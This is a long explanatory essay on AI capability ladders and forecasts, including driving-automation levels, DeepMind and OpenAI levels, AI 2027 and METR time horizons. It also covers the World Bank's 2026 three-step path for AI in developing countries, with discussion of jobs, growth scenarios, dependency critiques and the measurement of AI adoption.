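The laptops Peru gave its schools changed little over the following years, but AI systems improve every few months, so anyone forecasting their effects must also forecast their capabilities. Many forecasters use a capability ladder, a ranked list of levels they expect AI systems to reach. Like a stage theory, a ladder can have the levels in the right order but the wrong dates.

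### Driving automation

The best-known ladder comes from SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed, and a Level 2 system does both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as slow freeway traffic, but a person must be ready to take over when it signals. A Level 4 system also works only in certain conditions, but it can bring the car to a safe stop without help, so the passengers can sleep. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere a typical human driver could.

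SAE International's early summary of its driving automation levels, *Automated Driving*, described a "step-wise progression through the levels". Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) denies that the numbers imply an order of deployment or that a higher level is more sophisticated. Driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that copes with open roads and bad weather is much harder to build. The levels describe how the person and the system divide the driving, not how difficult the road is. No test can determine a system's level, so the manufacturer assigns it according to what it designed the system to do.

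Companies did not reach the levels of driving automation in order. In the early 2010s Google let employees try a system that drove on highways but needed them to stay alert. Cameras recorded them napping, putting on makeup and using their phones, so Google gave up on systems that rely on a human backup. Its self-driving project became Waymo, which opened a driverless (Level 4) taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Five months later, in Japan, Honda began leasing the first car with an approved Level 3 system.

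Companies also retreated from driverless cars. Ford had planned to skip Level 3, but in 2022 it shut down Argo AI, its self-driving venture, and turned to Level 2 and Level 3 systems. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise carried passengers in cars without drivers in San Francisco until 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next year.

Forecasts of driverless cars by about 2020 were much too early. In 2016 Ford promised a Level 4 car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride services by 2021. In 2018 Waymo and Jaguar announced plans to build up to 20,000 self-driving cars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

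Waymo provided about 14 million rides in 2025, or 38,000 a day, about 4 percent of the million a day it had announced. It has since opened in more American cities, and companies such as Baidu run similar services in China, but in late 2026 robotaxis still provide a tiny share of the world's car trips. The forecasters were right that driverless taxis would come, but a forecast in 2016 that people would still be driving nearly all cars in 2021 would have been more accurate than any of theirs.

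### DeepMind's levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind borrowed the idea of stages for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They wanted to replace arguments over whether a system "is" AGI with a set of levels. They rated performance against people who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who can write English. They also separated narrow systems, which do one kind of task, from general ones.

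| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (at first called Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
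| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system's level depends on how well it does most tasks. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. A system that beats every human at 45 of them and is useless at the other 55 would rank below Competent. A system that is exactly average at 98 and useless at 2 would probably rank as Competent, although many people would find the first system more impressive and possibly more dangerous.

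Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks count or how many a system must pass, though they thought the required share would be very high but not 100 percent. They left the tests to later work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls the levels a first step and proposes measuring a set of human cognitive abilities instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing the tests, so the company that wrote the ladder can revise it as it likes.

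The order of the performance levels is true by definition, because any system that beats 90 percent of people also beats 50 percent, so it provides no forecast. The levels are also very wide. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that the AI systems of about 2024 were still at the Emerging level, the same as the original ChatGPT, despite large improvements in between.

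Morris and colleagues came closer to a forecast in their separate scale for autonomy, which runs from AI as a tool through consultant, collaborator and an expert that leads the work to a fully autonomous agent. They expected better systems to make more autonomy possible but not necessary, since people might still prefer to stay in charge. They thought fully autonomous agents would probably need Exceptional AGI or superintelligence.

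By 2026 many people were letting AI agents work unsupervised for hours, long before any system performed at the 99th percentile on most tasks. Autonomy, at least in the ordinary sense of the word, therefore came sooner than the ladder implied. The researchers could answer that their top level requires an agent that behaves as its users intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. By that standard the forecast is still unresolved. They gave no dates, so its timing can't be scored.

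### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 Bloomberg obtained an OpenAI document that set out a ladder of its own, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) reproduces.

1. Chatbots: AI that can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners: AI that solves problems at a human level.
3. Agents: systems that can take actions.
4. Innovators: AI that can help with invention.
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization.

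PYMNTS, also drawing on Bloomberg, adds that a reasoner should solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and that an agent should act for a user over several days. OpenAI's leaders told staff that their systems were at Level 1 and close to Level 2. Axios suspected that the company had only replaced one vague term with several others.

Evidence could contradict the order of this ladder, since its definitions allow a system to invent things before it can reliably run errands. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later attached dates in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), writing that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived that year, that systems with "novel insights" would likely come in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might come in 2027.

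The dates have held up well so far. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, two months after telling staff that Level 2 was near. Novel insights arrived in 2026, as Altman had expected. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes how OpenAI came to the method. In October, OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that many results in computer science had relied on the hypothesis. Anthropic posted its own refutation and reported that an internal model had found the core algorithm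 with no human input.

AI settled famous open questions while its agents still failed at more than half of ordinary freelance jobs. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural designs and video animations. Evaluators judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

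Innovators therefore came before dependable agents, but this depends on the definition of "agent". According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes solution. Because they worked for more than three and a half days, they probably meet OpenAI's definition of Level 3. For this one kind of work, they may also resemble Level 5, an organization's worth of workers. The Navier–Stokes solution fits three of OpenAI's levels at once, so the levels fail Kuznets's test that each stage be distinguishable from the others.

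The order probably broke down because a computer can check a proof, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches, discard the failures and learn from the results. An architect's drawing is harder to check because the client has to like it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI's abilities "jagged" because, for example, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image. Placing AI on a single ladder assumes that abilities rise together, or at least in a predictable order. The gap between agents and innovators may also be brief, given how quickly the freelance score rose.

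### AI 2027 and its revisions

The most detailed ladder with dates is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published in April 2025 that describes month by month how AI might develop, ending with superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was already known for a 2021 essay forecasting the next five years. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the essay as resembling "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period.

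In *AI 2027*, AI takes over coding at the leading company, then all of AI research. It then improves itself much faster than people could improve it, and superintelligence follows later the same year, 2027. *AI 2027* called that the most likely single year but gave somewhat later median dates, meaning dates that AI was as likely to reach this level before as after.

They also filled the scenario with numbers so that readers could check it. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, later raised to 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. The scenario was about right in predicting that Chinese models would trail American ones by six months, as a later estimate put the gap at seven.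 It wrongly predicted that China's government would have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

The authors changed their forecasts several times, in both directions. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows three of them moving their dates later during 2025, toward FutureSearch's own more cautious forecast. In early 2026, two of them moved their dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

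One of their methods for dating the automated coder shows why the dates move so much. AI Futures Project starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. At an uplift of 2, programmers work twice as fast, so the gain is 1. If the gain doubles every d months, then:

months until the target = d × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, must rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the uplift would reach the target around May 2028. But a survey of Anthropic's employees gave a present uplift of 4, and a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take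 part. Like the old formula for foreign aid, the calculation depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows, and starting from an uplift of 4 moves the date to about September 2027, while starting from 1.2 moves it to about May 2029.

In November 2026 the group sharply revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this a probability below 4 percent. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team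 without AI.

From 2025, the central dates in these forecasts slipped by a year or more and then returned. Honest forecasters revise their dates as evidence arrives, but the revisions mean that any single date deserves little confidence. The forecasters have been much steadier about the order of their milestones. The definitions partly guarantee that order, because a company that still needs human coders cannot do without human researchers who code. Even so, the underlying abilities may not arrive in that order. The AI Futures Project cites early results in which one model matched human experts at "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running, on tasks with checkable answers, at a time when no company had an automated coder.

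Other dated forecasts can soon be checked. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6 percent, under its own definition.

### Time horizons and the forecasts that were too slow

Simple trends have often forecast AI better than ladders have. The most useful is the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. To measure task length, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and estimates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. If the model succeeds on half of the tasks that take people two hours, its time horizon is two hours.

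In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024. In November 2026 METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Over the twenty months between the two reports, doubling every seven months would have given a horizon of about 7 hours, and doubling every four months would have given 32 hours. Both extrapolations were much better than a forecast of no change, which would have given 1 hour, and the one based on the most recent years was close. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks. Extrapolating a time horizon also does not show what an AI system with a one-month horizon could do. Lifland and colleagues stopped relying on time horizons alone partly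 because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with results and found that most people had expected less AI progress than there was. The forecasts included some by superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting world events.

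| Forecast | Forecaster | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
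| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem like the Millennium problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most of the other forecasters but gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to eighteen months.

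Todd explains the errors partly by the choice of trend. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the old average, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. Pritchett and Summers's method for countries gives a similar compromise. For AI the compromise was a mistake, probably because the fast progress owed less to luck than a country's growth does. AI companies were deliberately spending far more on computing power and research each year. That growth in spending can slow if money, power or data run short, and Bengio and colleagues considered a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030.

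The scorecard mostly covers quantities measurable on a computer, and one writer chose which forecasts to include. Forecasts of driverless cars, which had to work on public roads, were wrong in the opposite direction. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by 2026, as Todd notes.

### A ladder of systems is not a ladder of countries

All of these ladders rank machines or the companies that build them. OpenAI's move from chatbots to reasoners did not imply that Kenya or Norway had moved up a step. People in both countries could open the same model on the same day, and a clinic that starts using AI in 2026 can begin with an agent without having used a chatbot. The central claim of a stage theory, that countries must pass through the steps in order, therefore does not apply to these ladders.

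Morris and colleagues deliberately made their levels independent of use, so a system qualifies if it could do the tasks, even if laws, costs or distrust keep everyone from using it. This makes sense for judging a technology, because a government's ban does not change what the technology can do. But it also means that the world could reach the top level while most people gained little, and adoption is already very uneven across countries. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* adds that being able to do many kinds of task is not enough to change a society unless AI also has the other features of a general-purpose technology.

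### Does diffusion limit what AI can do?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread through the economy. By "normal" they mean comparable to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. Researchers improve AI methods, then companies turn the methods into products, and then people and organizations change how they work. Better methods speed up only the first stage, and the rest depends on how fast firms reorganize, workers learn and regulators act.

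Their argument is strongest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also question how fast generative AI has spread. About 40 percent of American adults used it in 2024, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. As with earlier technologies, the number of users can rise much faster than the intensity of use.

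AI's economic effects have so far lagged behind its capabilities. Waymo has carried passengers without drivers for six years but still provides a tiny share of trips. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, less than a tenth of a percent of world output, although customers may gain more than they pay.

Those who expect faster change, including the *AI 2027* group, reply that AI requires less rebuilding than electricity did. A factory owner needed new buildings to get the most from electric motors, while an AI agent can use the same email, files and software as the employee it helps. An agent could also supply some of its own complements by writing the missing software or training the staff.

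AI that does AI research may face even fewer obstacles to adoption. The company that builds it is also its first user, so it has no customers to persuade and often no regulator to wait for. METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic is the best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. Lifland and colleagues point out that making all progress 1.7 times as fast matters much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, since research also depends on computing power, which faster employees do not increase. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, systems could become far more capable before most firms have adapted to earlier ones.

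Both sides can use the freelance results. Suppose a project costs $600 from a professional and $20 from an AI agent, and checking the agent's work costs another $100. If the agent fails, the client hires the professional after all. With a success rate of 2.5 percent, the average project costs 20 + 100 + 0.975 × 600 = $705, so using AI wastes money. At 41.3 percent it costs about $472, a saving of a fifth. A firm could sensibly have ignored agents in October 2025 and adopted them thirteen months later, which would look like a sudden jump. But if checking costs $250, the average at the higher success rate is $622, and hiring a professional is still cheaper. How fast agents spread therefore depends on the cost of checking as well as on their ability, and that cost is low for computer code and high for a building or a medical diagnosis.

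The two sides may both be right about different parts of the economy. A mathematical proof is useful as soon as a computer has checked it, and a faster algorithm can be in use within days. A new drug still has to go through years of trials, whether a person or an AI invented it. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be hard to defend if output grew much faster across many industries while firms were still organized as before. The opposing view would become less plausible if AI companies reported rapid progress for several more years but it remained hard to find in anyone else's results.

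## The World Bank's three-step path for AI

Most developing countries will use AI systems built by companies elsewhere, so their governments have to plan around a technology they do not control. In August 2026 the World Bank published its advice to them in *World Development Report 2026*, which considers what AI means for the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. The World Bank's (2026) press release describes "a clear, three-step path". Countries should first adopt existing tools, then adapt them to their own needs, and eventually advance to building frontier AI, the most capable models.

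A country adopts AI when its people use a tool without changing it, like a shop owner who asks a chatbot for marketing ideas. It adapts AI when local developers change a tool to suit the country. For example, the Buenos Aires city government upgraded its WhatsApp chatbot to guide people through more than 1,300 official procedures. Developers can also continue training an existing model on new data. More than 60 institutions from 15 countries did this to turn Meta's Llama 3 into Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America. To advance, a country has to build its own frontier models and the infrastructure that runs them.

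Each step needs more money, skills and infrastructure than the one before. The World Bank thinks that every developing country needs to adopt and adapt AI, that adaptation will bring most of them the largest gains, and that only a few need to advance.

### Capabilities, concentration and complements

One argument for adopting AI in poor countries is that it can do work that requires judgment, such as reading a medical scan, and these countries have few people trained to do it. In 2019 sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with a world average of 16.7. An AI tool could let a nurse do some of a specialist's screening, or help the few specialists see more patients.

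The World Bank next notes that a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, control the best models, chips and data centers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are expected to invest more than $750 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's annual GDP. Few countries can match that, but they don't have to, because serving one more user costs very little once a company has trained a model. Between late 2022 and late 2024, the price of processing a million tokens (fragments of text) with a model about as good as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 to 7 cents. Some companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so that anyone can download and modify them.

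Cheap access to an AI tool is not enough, because the tool needs complements such as electricity, usually an internet connection, and people who know how to use it. It also has to suit local conditions. Google Health tested software in Thai clinics to screen photographs for a diabetic eye disease. The software rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' pictures because the lighting differed from that in its training images, and slow internet held up the queue. A model trained on British hospital records to sort patients who might have COVID-19 performed much worse on records from two hospitals in Vietnam.

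Complements are often missing because nobody earns money by providing them. Many governments make electricity companies sell power to villages below cost and then reimburse them late. Each extra unit sold adds to the companies' losses, so they ration supply. The World Bank's concept note *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, which preceded the final version, listed the difficulty of leapfrogging earlier general-purpose technologies as an obstacle. In low-income countries, fewer than half of people have electricity and about a quarter have internet access.

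A tool can also work perfectly and still not be worth buying. Suppose an automatic checkout costs $8,000 a year and replaces one cashier. A shop that buys it saves money where cashiers earn $30,000 a year but loses money where they earn $2,000.

### The case for small AI

"Small AI" is the World Bank's term for tools that work where power, connections and devices are scarce. Nuru, for example, runs on a phone without internet access and diagnoses crop diseases from a photo of a leaf. Another example, Ask Viamo Anything, uses a large model in a distant data center. Users call a local number on a basic phone, ask a question aloud and hear the answer, so they don't need a smartphone or the ability to read.

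A model with up to about 10 billion parameters, or weights, fits on a phone or laptop. One with more than 100 billion needs a data center, and its users need a constant connection. In 2022 the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, and by 2024 the smallest had 3.8 billion. A country that waited two years could therefore run a model of that capability on a phone instead of in a data center.

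Waiting does little harm when the task is to identify a diseased leaf, but it can do more in fraud detection or defense against hackers, where the attackers may be using the newest models. Small models are also worse at complex or open-ended tasks, though a specialized one can beat a much larger model at the task it was trained for, as one did in a test of hate speech detection on Nigerian Twitter.

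Companies may not build small AI even where it would help, because the people who most need it often can't pay for it. The World Bank therefore wants governments to open up their data, give developers access to computing power and, when buying AI, favor tools that work offline.

### How far the path is a stage theory

The World Bank calls adopting, adapting and then advancing "the proven path to prosperity". This sounds like Rostow's theory, but the World Bank makes fewer of the claims that a stage theory needs. It says that the steps come in order, that every developing country should take the first two, and that building complements moves countries from one step to the next. It gives no timetable.

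It also accepts that a country could slip back. A country that adapts open models depends on foreign companies to keep releasing them, and the share of notable new models that are open fell from 56 percent in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025. Meta, which had released several strong open models, launched Muse Spark as a closed model in 2026. If the releases stopped, developers would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would become outdated.

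The word "proven" can only refer to earlier technologies, since the World Bank itself says definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth or improving services at scale is "hard to find". Its best example is Malaysia, which spent decades assembling and testing chips and making older types before a local firm, SkyeChip, launched the country's first advanced AI chip in 2025. But the Philippines has also assembled and tested chips since the 1970s, and its chip industry still does mostly that. One success does not show how often countries on this path reach the last step. De Long found the same problem in Baumol's sample of sixteen countries.

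The order of the steps is based mainly on cost. A government with little money can buy a chatbot subscription but not a data center, so it makes sense to start with the subscription. This would be good advice even if no country had ever followed the path before.

The World Bank says AI could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It mainly means that AI could bring medical, legal, educational and farming expertise to people who lack it. To reach the 2019 world average, sub-Saharan Africa's number of doctors per person would have to grow by about 1.8 percent a year for a century, or by 19 percent a year for a decade. No country trains doctors at anything like the faster rate, so AI would have to do much of doctors' work. The claim is hard to test because it gives no figure, such as the share of patients who should get a correct diagnosis by 2036, and is only about what AI "could"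 do, which is consistent with almost any outcome.

### Sarvam, Falcon and InkubaLM

The World Bank cites models from India, the United Arab Emirates and Africa as signs that some countries are already advancing. India fits the sequence best, since the Indian company Sarvam AI has moved from modifying existing models to building its own. The government gave Sarvam access to more than 4,000 NVIDIA chips for six months, and in February 2026 Sarvam launched two models trained entirely in India, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

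The United Arab Emirates took the steps in a different order. Its Technology Innovation Institute first built the Falcon models, then extended them with Arabic text and regional dialects. The country's wealth probably explains its early start better than any experience of adapting foreign tools does.

The company Lelapa AI trained InkubaLM from scratch on five African languages. The model is much smaller and less capable than frontier models. The World Bank defines advancing as building frontier models, but it counts InkubaLM as an example because its developers started from scratch. Elsewhere the Bank treats building from scratch as the most demanding way to adapt AI to a place. The same model can therefore count as adaptation or advancement, which is the kind of overlap that Kuznets said a stage theory must avoid.

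A whole country is also hard to place on a single step. In India, Sarvam trains large models, thousands of programmers adapt foreign ones, and many villages still lack a reliable connection. A forecaster who placed India at the third step would learn little about when a farmer there will first use AI.

### Jobs open to automation and assistance

The World Bank's job figures come from ratings of how much of each occupation's work generative AI could do. The World Bank compares the two groups of countries like this:

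| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI could automate | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Generative AI could assist | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Little or no effect | 79.3% | 67.1% |

In developing countries there are about 3.6 jobs that AI could assist for each one it could automate, compared with 1.3 in rich countries. This is the strongest part of the World Bank's case for optimism. But the figures describe what AI could do with today's jobs, not when, so they do not predict how many people will lose work. They also depend on the researchers' decision to count roughly the top quarter of occupations as open to AI, and a lower cutoff gives higher shares. This may be why Gill, in the foreword, puts the jobs open to automation at "less than a tenth" in developing countries and "more than a third" in rich ones.

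The advantage could disappear if AI learns to do manual work. The World Bank modeled a scenario in which 10 percent of the remaining occupations become open to AI each year. By 2035, more than half of jobs in developing countries would be open to it. At 2.5 percent a year, the share would be about 25 percent. Few jobs are at risk now, but some of them, such as outsourced office work, are among the best in these countries.

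### Growth forecasts and the income gap

The World Bank is looking for a new source of growth because the old ones have weakened. It estimates that the world's potential growth (the rate economies can sustain) fell from 3.6 percent a year in the 2000s to 2.8 percent in the 2010s, and it expects about 2.2 percent this decade, according to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*.

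Economists usually estimate what AI might add to productivity by multiplying the share of output from tasks AI can help with, the share of those tasks where firms use it, and the fraction of cost it saves on each. If those tasks make up 20 percent of a rich country's output, firms use AI for a quarter of them, and it saves 15 percent of the cost, productivity rises by 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.75 percent. In a poorer country where the tasks make up 16 percent of output and firms use AI for a tenth of them, the same saving raises productivity by 0.24 percent. If that country used AI as widely as the rich one, the gain would be 0.60 percent.

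The World Bank finds that, across 52 countries, the expected gains from AI are more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones, and that lower adoption accounts for about two-thirds of the difference. Gill nevertheless writes in the foreword that developing economies have "more to gain" from it than richer ones. Both statements might be true, because the calculation gives little weight to services that people can't yet buy. If specialist diagnosis makes up 0.1 percent of a country's output, halving its cost adds almost nothing to measured productivity, however much it matters to patients who have never seen a specialist.

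The table shows the most optimistic of the World Bank's growth scenarios for the 2020s. The last row applies these rates to later decades as an illustration.

| | Without AI | Most optimistic AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, advanced economies | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Yearly growth, developing economies | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Developing economies' lead | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Years to halve the ratio of rich to developing output | about 25 | about 56 |

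The number of years comes from this formula, with growth written as a decimal:

years = ln 2 ÷ ln((1 + developing growth) ÷ (1 + advanced growth))

After ten years, AI would raise output by about 8 percent in developing economies and about 26 percent in advanced ones, compared with a path without it. But developing economies would catch up less than half as fast as they would without AI. The illustration uses total output. Income per person would converge even more slowly because developing countries' populations are growing faster. If their populations grow 0.7 percentage points a year faster, the ratio of income per person in advanced economies to that in developing ones would halve in about 33 years without AI and about 126 years with it.

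These scenarios span a wide range. In the least optimistic one, AI raises advanced economies' growth only from 1.2 to 1.3 percent. The World Bank applies the scenarios to average growth over the 2020s, but published them in 2026. If advanced economies grew by 1.2 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, they would have to grow by more than 7 percent a year from 2026 to 2029 to average 3.6 percent. The figures make more sense as growth in a year when AI has its full effect, but then there is no set date for checking them.

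The growth forecasts assume that AI adoption stays at its current level. The World Bank also forecasts adoption, and expects the gap between rich and developing countries in the share of people using AI to widen from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035. The share in developing countries would still rise more than tenfold.

The forecast assumes that AI will spread much as the internet did, reaching 95 percent of people in rich countries and 75 percent in developing ones by 2055. As with any S-shaped curve, early figures cannot show whether these ceilings are right. In a more hopeful scenario, the World Bank sets both ceilings at 95 percent, so the gap closes by 2055. The forecast's starting figures count only ChatGPT users, so they miss people who use other systems, such as China's DeepSeek.

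### The dependence objection

Critics of modernization theory thought that poor countries were held back by the path rich countries had taken, rather than at an earlier stage of it. Around 1950 the economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer argued that countries that export raw materials have to sell more and more of them to buy the same machines. In the 1960s dependency theorists such as Andre Gunder Frank went further, claiming that trade with rich countries kept poor ones poor. In 2020 the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane similarly argued that AI from Western companies suits African problems badly, crowds out local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure.

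The World Bank's own evidence supports part of this argument. Models tend to improve as more people use them, so a developing country that adopts a foreign tool may help the leader pull further ahead and make the third step harder to reach. Fewer than 1 percent of the about 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries work on advancing the technology. Even Sarvam trained its models on American-designed chips.

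Raw materials follow the older pattern. Guinea has the world's largest reserves of bauxite, the ore from which refiners extract gallium for high-performance chips. In 2022 it sent 81.5 percent of its bauxite exports to China, which produces 99 percent of the world's gallium.

The World Bank agrees that countries that only adopt AI may become too dependent on outside suppliers, but it thinks building everything at home would cost too much and still leave a country relying on foreign chips. It recommends buying from several countries, using open models, sharing data centers with neighbors and making sure one supplier's product can replace another's. It admits that combining American and Chinese systems can create technical problems and conflicting legal obligations.

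The cost of relying on a supplier depends partly on how easily the buyer can leave. Suppose a ministry pays an AI supplier $1 million a year and a rival offers the same service for $800,000. If moving the ministry's records would cost $900,000, switching would take four and a half years to pay for itself, so the supplier can keep charging more. If the original contract requires the supplier to keep records in a form another company can read, and moving them costs $200,000, switching would pay for itself in one year. The World Bank advises governments to include such terms in their contracts.

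Birhane's objection is harder to answer where it concerns learning. Adopting foreign technology does not always lead to lasting dependence. South Korean firms started with foreign machines and eventually competed with the companies that made them, but they learned by making things. A company that adapts an open model also learns, while a clinic that subscribes to a finished tool may learn only how to use it. If the critics are right, ten years after adopting AI widely, countries will still have few developers who can modify it and will be spending a growing share of their AI budgets abroad. The World Bank's path implies the opposite, at least for countries that go on to adapt the technology.

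## Measured AI use and results outside rich countries

Generative AI reached poorer countries much sooner than earlier technologies did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within six months middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic, according to the World Bank. Rich countries had been about 20 years ahead with computers and the internet. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, more than 1.2 billion people used AI tools in the first three years.

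Middle-income countries account for half of the traffic but have about three-quarters of the world's people. Low-income countries have about 9 percent of the world's people but accounted for less than 1 percent of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024, according to an estimate cited by Daepp and Slaughter (2026) in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*. The World Bank reports that by April 2025, about 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries. AI arrived early in poor countries, but few people there used it. Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern for twentieth-century technologies.

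### How Microsoft and Anthropic measure use

Nobody counts AI users directly, so researchers estimate them from the records of individual companies. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI in 147 economies. Microsoft starts with Windows users who agree to share data and are active for at least 90 minutes a month, and calculates the share who visit ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek or any of 15 other AI services. It multiplies this share by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet. To include phones, it assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide their other web use.

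Suppose 40 percent of working-age people in a country have a computer, and 20 percent of computer users use AI. AI users on computers are then 8 percent of the working-age population. If the country's mobile web traffic is one and a half times its desktop traffic, Microsoft's method adds 12 percentage points for phones and subtracts about 1 point for people who use AI on both, which gives 19 percent. More than half of these AI users are people Microsoft never observed, and the proportion is highest in poor countries, where most people go online by phone.

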